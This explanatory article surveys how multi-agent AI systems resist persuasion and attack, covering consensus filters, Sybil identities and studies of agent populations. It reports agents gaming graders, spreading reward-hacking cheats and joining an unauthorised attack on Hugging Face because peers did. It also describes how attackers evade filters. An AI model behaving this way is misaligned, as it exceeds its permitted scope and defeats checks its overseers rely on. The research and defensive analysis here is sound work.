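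AI agents can easily sign their messages, but signatures do not prevent persuasion. In the Byzantine generals problem, a loyal general follows the procedure and passes on what it heard. But an attacker can persuade an honest assistant, which then truthfully reports, with a genuine signature, that it now favours the hotel. The number of agents arguing for the attacker's answer can therefore grow during the discussion, whereas the theorem limits the number of traitors from the start.

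### Discarding the most extreme values

The generals' procedure requires a lot of messages. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, study a cheaper one, in which an agent needs to know only its neighbours' values and a limit F on how many of those neighbours may be attackers. In each round, every honest agent does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
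2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Of the values below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose the six stargazing assistants form a complete network and use F = 1. The honest ones put 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 on the hotel, and the stubborn one puts 1. The assistant at 0.2 discards the 1 and the 0.1, then averages 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, which gives 0.225. Without the stubborn assistant, it would have discarded the 0.3 instead of the 1 and stayed at 0.2, so the attack moves it by only 0.025. A plain average of all six values would have moved it to 0.33.

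Attackers cannot pull the honest agents outside the range of their starting values if each honest agent has at most F attackers among its neighbours. Any value above every honest value must come from an attacker, and an honest agent receives at most F of these, so it discards them all. It also discards any value below every honest value, for the same reason. In the example, no honest assistant's belief in the hotel can exceed 0.3, whereas plain averaging would eventually bring them all to 1. The protection is weaker when the honest agents disagree widely. If one of them had started at 0.9, the attacker could push the group towards 0.9.

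The agents should agree as well as stay in the range. For agreement, LeBlanc and colleagues introduce a network property called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least r neighbours outside that group. The filter guarantees agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust.

The number 2F + 1 comes from comparing the honest agents with the highest value and those with the lowest. Suppose an agent in the highest group has 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group. At most F of these are attackers, so at least F + 1 are honest agents with lower values. The agent discards at most F low values, so it keeps at least one lower honest value, which reduces its own. The same argument works in reverse for the lowest group, so the range of honest values keeps shrinking.

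A complete network of six agents is 3-robust, just enough to withstand one attacker, because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most three members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group. However, a network with many links can still fail to agree. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes a network of two groups in which every agent has only one neighbour outside its own group. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, every agent discards the only value that differs from its own, so no agent ever changes its value, even without an attacker. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022), networks that are only 2F-robust can also fail to agree.

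In a star, the filter prevents all cooperation. A leaf with F = 1 receives a value only from the hub, so whenever that value differs from its own, the leaf discards it as the most extreme. The hub therefore can't influence the leaves, whether it is honest or attacking, and each leaf keeps its starting belief forever.

### From numbers to arguments

The filter's guarantee applies to agents that average numbers exactly. Language-model agents may fail to agree even when nobody attacks them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of language-model agents a very simple task. Each agent started with a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of these starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification and voted on whether to stop. The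 game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs without traitors ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen, so adding honest agents as a defence can make agreement harder. Mentioning possible traitors in the prompt also lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

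The researchers then added one to four traitors to eight honest agents, and success collapsed even with one. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few stopped with a wrong or inconsistent result. This is weak evidence that the groups could resist persuasion, because the traitors had instructions to prevent agreement and no number of their own to promote. The voting rule also helped the traitors. With four traitors among twelve agents, the group could stop only if all eight honest agents voted to stop or a traitor voted with them. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one traitor strategy and two small models from one family.

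Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, added a filter to a similar game. Fifteen honest agents built on a small Llama model had to agree on a number while traitors pushed towards both ends of the scale. Before each round, the filter removed the highest and lowest proposals, and each agent then chose its next number from what was left. In one test, the filter always removed six values from each end, however many traitors there were.

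| Traitors | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the difference is large. The filter helped even without traitors, so removing them can't be its only effect. It discards the six highest and six lowest of about fifteen values, so an agent sees only two or three numbers from the middle, which are usually close together. The filter also kept working with more traitors than the classical bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that the bound applies to the worst possible adversary, while their traitors proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes. A traitor that stayed within the honest agents' range could evade the filter.

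Arguments are harder to filter than numbers because they have no natural order. Multiple-choice answers, such as "store" for where to find a jellyfish, can't be ranked either, so a filter can't drop the highest and lowest. It could drop the rarest answer, but that would also discard a correction from a lone agent that had noticed everyone else's mistake. When agents state probabilities, the filter can limit how far those numbers move in one step of averaging, but a language model that has already read the attacker's argument may still change its own number because of it.

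In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) have agents filter answers by judged quality instead of numerical order. Each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It drops up to F of the lowest-scoring neighbours' answers, but only those that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. They compared this method with an earlier one that relies on the confidence each sender reports, using groups of four strong agents, two weaker ones and an attacker that always claimed complete confidence.

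On 30 commonsense questions in a complete network, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% when they relied on reported confidence, but only from 83% to 82% when they scored the answers themselves. On 100 mathematics problems, it fell from 81% to 50% with reported confidence and from 81% to 78% with their own scores. The weaker agents improved from 26% to 34% on the mathematics problems when agents scored the answers themselves. Agents should therefore ignore a sender's claims about its own reliability. However, scoring the answers mostly preserved the strong agents' existing accuracy, and they gained nothing from the discussion.

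The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it is for numbers. Under Lee and colleagues' conditions, every answer that survives scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent, but it may still be wrong. A model persuaded by an attacker's argument may well give it a high score, and so may all the other agents built on that model. The method probably works best on problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, such as mathematics, and worst on matters of opinion.

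### One owner with many agents

All of these defences depend on counting agents, whether as a majority, a limit F or a growing number of honest participants. Douceur (2002) describes in *The Sybil Attack* how one participant in an open network can undermine these counts by registering many identities. Douceur shows that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have similar resources.

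Suppose 100 honest agents with ψ = 0.6 form a complete network and pay equal attention to everyone. An attacker with one identity has a weight of 0.015 in each honest agent's final belief. With ten identities, the attacker's combined weight is 0.12, and with 100 it is 0.43. Fifty identities break the generals' bound, because tolerating 50 traitors requires at least 151 participants and the network would have only 150. A filter with F = 1 fails when one owner controls two of an agent's neighbours and both report the same extreme value, because it discards only one of them.

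An agent with many identities can also manufacture a reputation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of an agent that uses three identities to report good experiences with a fourth. An attacker can do the same by compromising other people's agents, which checks at registration would not detect. The framework also proposes monitoring whole populations for unusual patterns, but says the infrastructure to do this in open environments doesn't exist yet.

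Identity checks make the attack more expensive. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes to tie every agent to a legal entity that has passed an identity check, with a cryptographic proof in place of the usual paperwork. An attacker would then have to pay for each new owner, and each owner would be accountable for what its agents do. These checks would be most useful if agents divided their attention by owner instead of by agent. If the 100 identities in the example had to share the attention given to one agent, their combined weight would fall from 0.43 back to 0.015.

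However, a valid identity doesn't show whether an agent acts independently of others or which model is behind it. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes an adversary that directs a swarm of agents, each with a valid identity. An owner could set up several companies, or several real owners could collude. Reputation systems for open networks assume that a participant stays roughly the same over time, and *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that they don't directly address an agent whose code is replaced or that behaves differently on another topic. An owner could build up a good record with an honest agent and then replace it with a stubborn persuader, much as the adaptive attacker earned trust during the warm-up.

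Identity checks also can't make opinions independent. Ten assistants with ten verified owners may all be repeating one persuader's argument, and a listener could discount their agreement correctly only if it knew where each assistant got the argument.

### Limits on hubs

Because an attacker gains most from a central position, a network's designers can also limit how much depends on any one agent. The easiest way is often to give the leaves other agents to listen to. Suppose each leaf of a star also exchanges messages with two other leaves, so that the leaves form a ring around the hub, and divides its attention equally among its three neighbors. With ψ = 0.6, an attacking hub's weight in every leaf's final belief drops from 0.60 to 0.33. This takes one extra link per leaf, however large the star is.

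A network can have large hubs and still be robust enough for the filter to work. LeBlanc and colleagues show that preferential attachment, the process that produces large hubs, can build robust networks. If the network starts from a 3-robust core and every newcomer links to at least three existing agents, it stays 3-robust as it grows. Even if a hub with 10,000 contacts attacks, each contact can then use the filter to discard the hub's value, as it could any other neighbour's. The star is so vulnerable because its leaves have no neighbours except the hub, and requiring a minimum number of contacts for every agent would fix that without limiting the hub.

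A cap on each agent's links would also remove the best positions for committed agents trying to overturn a convention. But it would slow honest coordination, since hubs spread good information as quickly as bad. It would also be hard to enforce without identity checks, because an owner could split one large hub into many small identities that all repeat the same message.

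## Evidence from deployed and long-running agent populations

Most of the experiments described so far were short, and researchers decided who could talk to whom. Since early 2026, agents have also met in populations that run for days or weeks, including a public forum for AI agents. These populations have large hubs, and some contain agents that nothing seems to deter. It is much harder to tell in these populations whether one agent changed another's position, because agents built on the same model may react similarly to the same situation without influencing each other.

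### Who gets attention on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion forum similar to Reddit, where AI agents post and vote while people watch. It opened on 28 January 2026 and reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analysed the forum's first twelve days, using 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from 15,083 accounts. It drew a link from each commenter to the author of the post.

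Attention was extremely unequal. The top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of all upvotes, while the median account received nine. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 if one account gets everything, was 0.992 for upvotes but only 0.601 for posts written. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a similar result, in which the top 10% of posts drew 96.64% of upvotes.

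Upvotes can't show who influenced whom, because Moltbook publishes only the totals. One post had 886,840 upvotes, about 59 times the number of accounts that Price and colleagues saw post or comment. Most of those votes must have come from otherwise silent accounts or from repeat voting.

Comments are better evidence of attention, since an agent that comments on a post has presumably read it. The hubs are smaller by this measure. The account with the most commenters received comments from 423 others, or 3% of the 14,067 accounts in the comment network. Only about 1% of links ran in both directions. Both figures are minimums, because the data include at most 100 comments per post and omit replies to comments, where two agents would argue back and forth.

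A stubborn agent typically receives attention without returning it, and some popular accounts fit this pattern better than others. The account Senator_Tommy received comments from 288 accounts but commented on the posts of only 12. In contrast, the account with 423 commenters commented on the posts of 401 others. An agent can read posts without commenting on them, so these counts don't measure stubbornness directly.

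The earliest quarter of accounts to join averaged 1,692 upvotes each, while the latest quarter averaged 1.9. Preferential attachment, in which newcomers connect mainly to established accounts, would produce this pattern, but early accounts also had more time to collect votes, and their owners may have been more skilled. If newcomers do behave this way, an attacker would gain by joining early, because it takes far fewer committed agents to overturn a convention when they are the network's hubs.

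None of this shows that any agent changed its position because of another. Price and colleagues avoid claims about belief or intent. Of the accounts they observed, 46% posted or commented only once, so they have no later position to compare with the first, and half were active for less than two and a half minutes.

Researchers also can't tell from the public data which behavior was the agents' own and which came from people. Moltbook did little to verify whether an agent or a person ran an account, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a news report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Even a genuine agent may post what its owner told it to. For example, Price and colleagues found a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano. The accounts may belong to one owner, or to several enthusiasts whose agents found the same communities,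 and in either case the cluster could have formed without one account persuading the rest.

Moltbook's operator (Meta since March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function*, 2026) could settle much of this. It would have to record which posts each agent loaded and its owner's instructions, and privately ask agents for their positions before and after a post appears, because agents rarely announce a change. For a comparison group, it could hide the post from a random half of the agents that would otherwise have seen it.

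In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break deployed agents that each had an owner and could receive e-mails and chat messages from strangers. Because the adversaries were people, the study is better evidence of how people mislead agents than of how agents mislead each other.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

A simulation gives researchers far better records than a public forum. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town whose agents have more than 120 tools and three kinds of long-term memory, and govern themselves by voting. One aim was to study how agents from different model families influence each other over weeks.

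*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) summarises the first season, in which five towns started from the same conditions and ran for 15 days. Agents could steal, threaten, punch and burn down buildings, and nothing enforced the towns' laws. The town of Grok 4.1 Fast agents was so violent that all ten were dead within four days. The Gemini 3 Flash town was also very violent, but all ten agents survived. All ten GPT-5-mini agents died, though there was little violence in their town. The fourth town ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fifth mixed the models, and three of its agents survived.

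Most agents in a town can turn violent without any contagion if all ten are copies of a model that is prone to violence. The large differences between models suggest that this happened at least in part.

The mixed town is more informative because agents there met others with different habits. Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson violence* reports that the Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but adopted coercive tactics in the mixed one, which the researchers call "normative drift". But the Claude agents in the mixed town both saw others use coercion and had to live with agents that might use it on them. A Claude agent that threatens a thief may be defending itself, with no change in what it thinks is acceptable.

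To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record which crimes each Claude agent witnessed and which it suffered, along with its private view of coercion before and after. They could compare the victims with Claude agents that read about the others' crimes but were never victims. They would also need to run many towns, because the result from a single mixed town may reflect chance. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulation and ran it 79 times, runs with identical rules turned out very differently.

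In the rebuilt town, every agent ran on the same Grok model, but one agent, Anchor, had a profile that rewarded conflict. In the third of four studies, Anchor committed between 86% and 100% of all crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The other agents mostly did not follow Anchor's example, so a stubborn agent can dominate a town's crime figures without changing how most others behave.

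This is only weak evidence that agents resist bad examples. Anchor's goal was conflict, so it had no particular reason to recruit others, and the runs lasted just two or three game days. Running the same town without Anchor would show how many of the other agents' few crimes were due to its influence.

### The July 2026 incident

The agent that took another's "GO" for authorisation was part of a much larger event in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents recruited and pressured one another. Recruiters persuaded other agents to risk failing their own tasks by taking part in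 experiments, and one reluctant agent gave in after a peer argued that its sacrifice would save hundreds. Refusals were rare, but one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out.

Pressure was probably not the main reason for joining. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results in detail. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about how their test was scored, 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping peers. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal model, many had the same kind of impossible task, and an OpenAI researcher said the agents had received some training in collaboration. Shared goals and training may therefore be as good an explanation for the joining as persuasion.

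One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the scope of its task but that it should continue because of "peers doing it". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also highlights this line. It is direct evidence that some agents took their peers' conduct as a justification, but it can't show how many would have joined the attack without that justification.

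Much of the necessary record exists for this incident. Wijk and colleagues could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and the transcripts include the agents' reasoning before and after. They lack a comparison group. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part in the exchange, but those agents may have differed from the start, since an agent with a solvable task had less reason to look for help. A fair comparison would need agents with the same model and task, some of which never saw a message from a peer.

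How much attention an agent pays to its peers also depends on its model, and can vary widely even within one model family. In a partial reproduction of the incident, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2 mentioned other agents in its reasoning in just 2% of cases, despite clear signs of their presence. GLM 5.3 did so in 92% of cases and then often shared what it had found. The paper predicts that agents will become more interested in their peers as developers train more of them in groups.

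### Separating influence from similarity

Suppose 1,000 assistants are choosing a place to watch meteors when the road to the valley closes. An agent that promotes the city hotel messages 500 of them, and 300 of those switch to the hotel. The promoter's influence is the difference between that number and the number who switch among the 500 it didn't message. If that second number is also 300, the promoter had no effect, even though 300 agents changed their position right after reading its message.

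This calculation assumes that the assistants that get the message are chosen at random, and that the other group never hears from them. If the first converts pass the argument on, the other group switches too, and a successful cascade won't show up in the comparison. To measure a cascade, researchers therefore have to compare whole networks, some with the stubborn agent and some without it.

A false belief from the July incident shows why such a comparison is needed. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI used no such scorer. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) notes that one agent passed this mistake on with its findings, and its successors accepted it. That looks like a persuasion cascade, but agents had also read the same published description of the test, which could have led many of them to the same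 mistake independently. The transcripts could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether an agent stated the belief before or after reading about it from a peer.

Timing sometimes gives better evidence that a behavior spread from one agent to others. Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind report on 100 agents that worked together on 71 open mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 after 57 minutes, when one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. In the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through a shared library, and the group used it to have the other 34 marked as solved. Independent discovery could hardly explain such a sudden change. But the spread doesn't show that any agent's argument was persuasive, because each agent could see that the exploit worked. Some agents were reluctant at first, and DeepMind attributes their change of course to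 competitive pressure, which changed their incentives.

Agents can also have good reasons to copy each other. In *Athanor* (2026), four research agents tried to improve language models, and the logs record who read whose files. After one agent changed its training method, the other three adopted the change within six hours, and two credited that agent in their notes. This is unusually clear evidence of who influenced whom. The influence was also desirable, since every model was scored on a shared set of tests and the agents could see which results were worth building on.

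*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most thorough controlled comparison. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden cheat could pass. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases and the rest in 2%. When the honest agents said nothing, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, compared with 12% by then when they warned the others about the faulty test.

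The planted agent did not cause all of the cheating. Its six neighbours were only about 3% of the 191 ordinary agents in a network, so most of the 11% who cheated in that first round must have copied another agent or thought of the cheat themselves. In a separate test, Vaid found that agents who saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14% of the time without seeing any cheat, while none cheated when the record of teammates' work was empty. Some agents therefore cheated because honest work kept failing, and similar agents reacted to this in the same way. Running the same network without a planted cheater would show how much of the final 30% was due to the cheater's example.

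On a second problem, no ordinary agent in the networks cheated, despite the planted cheater. One persistent agent can therefore lead many others to imitate it on one task and have no visible effect on another.

Vaid also separated the content of a message from the approval attached to it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the team's record marked as accepted. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% copied it. The code was identical, so the 28-percentage-point difference must come from the sign of approval. The agents that still copied the cheat may have done so because it passed the test. Susceptibility also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

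Such comparisons are possible when one researcher controls every agent and sees every message. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports that single malicious messages spread through a network of agents, even among frontier models such as GPT-5. The information could pass through chains of agents that didn't know they were part of an attack, so the source was hard to trace from any one agent's point of view. The paper also reports that a small fraction of agents adopted security habits that limited the spread.

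In an open population, each owner has only its own agent's log, so owners would have to pool their records to trace an argument back to its source. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a system that could help, in which every party holds a signed record of all actions and can check each entry. Two of the three researchers designed the underlying protocol, and they acknowledge that its rules provide no way to judge how a permitted message affects the agents that read it. Such a record could show who sent each message and when, but someone would still have to measure the recipients' beliefs before and after they read it.
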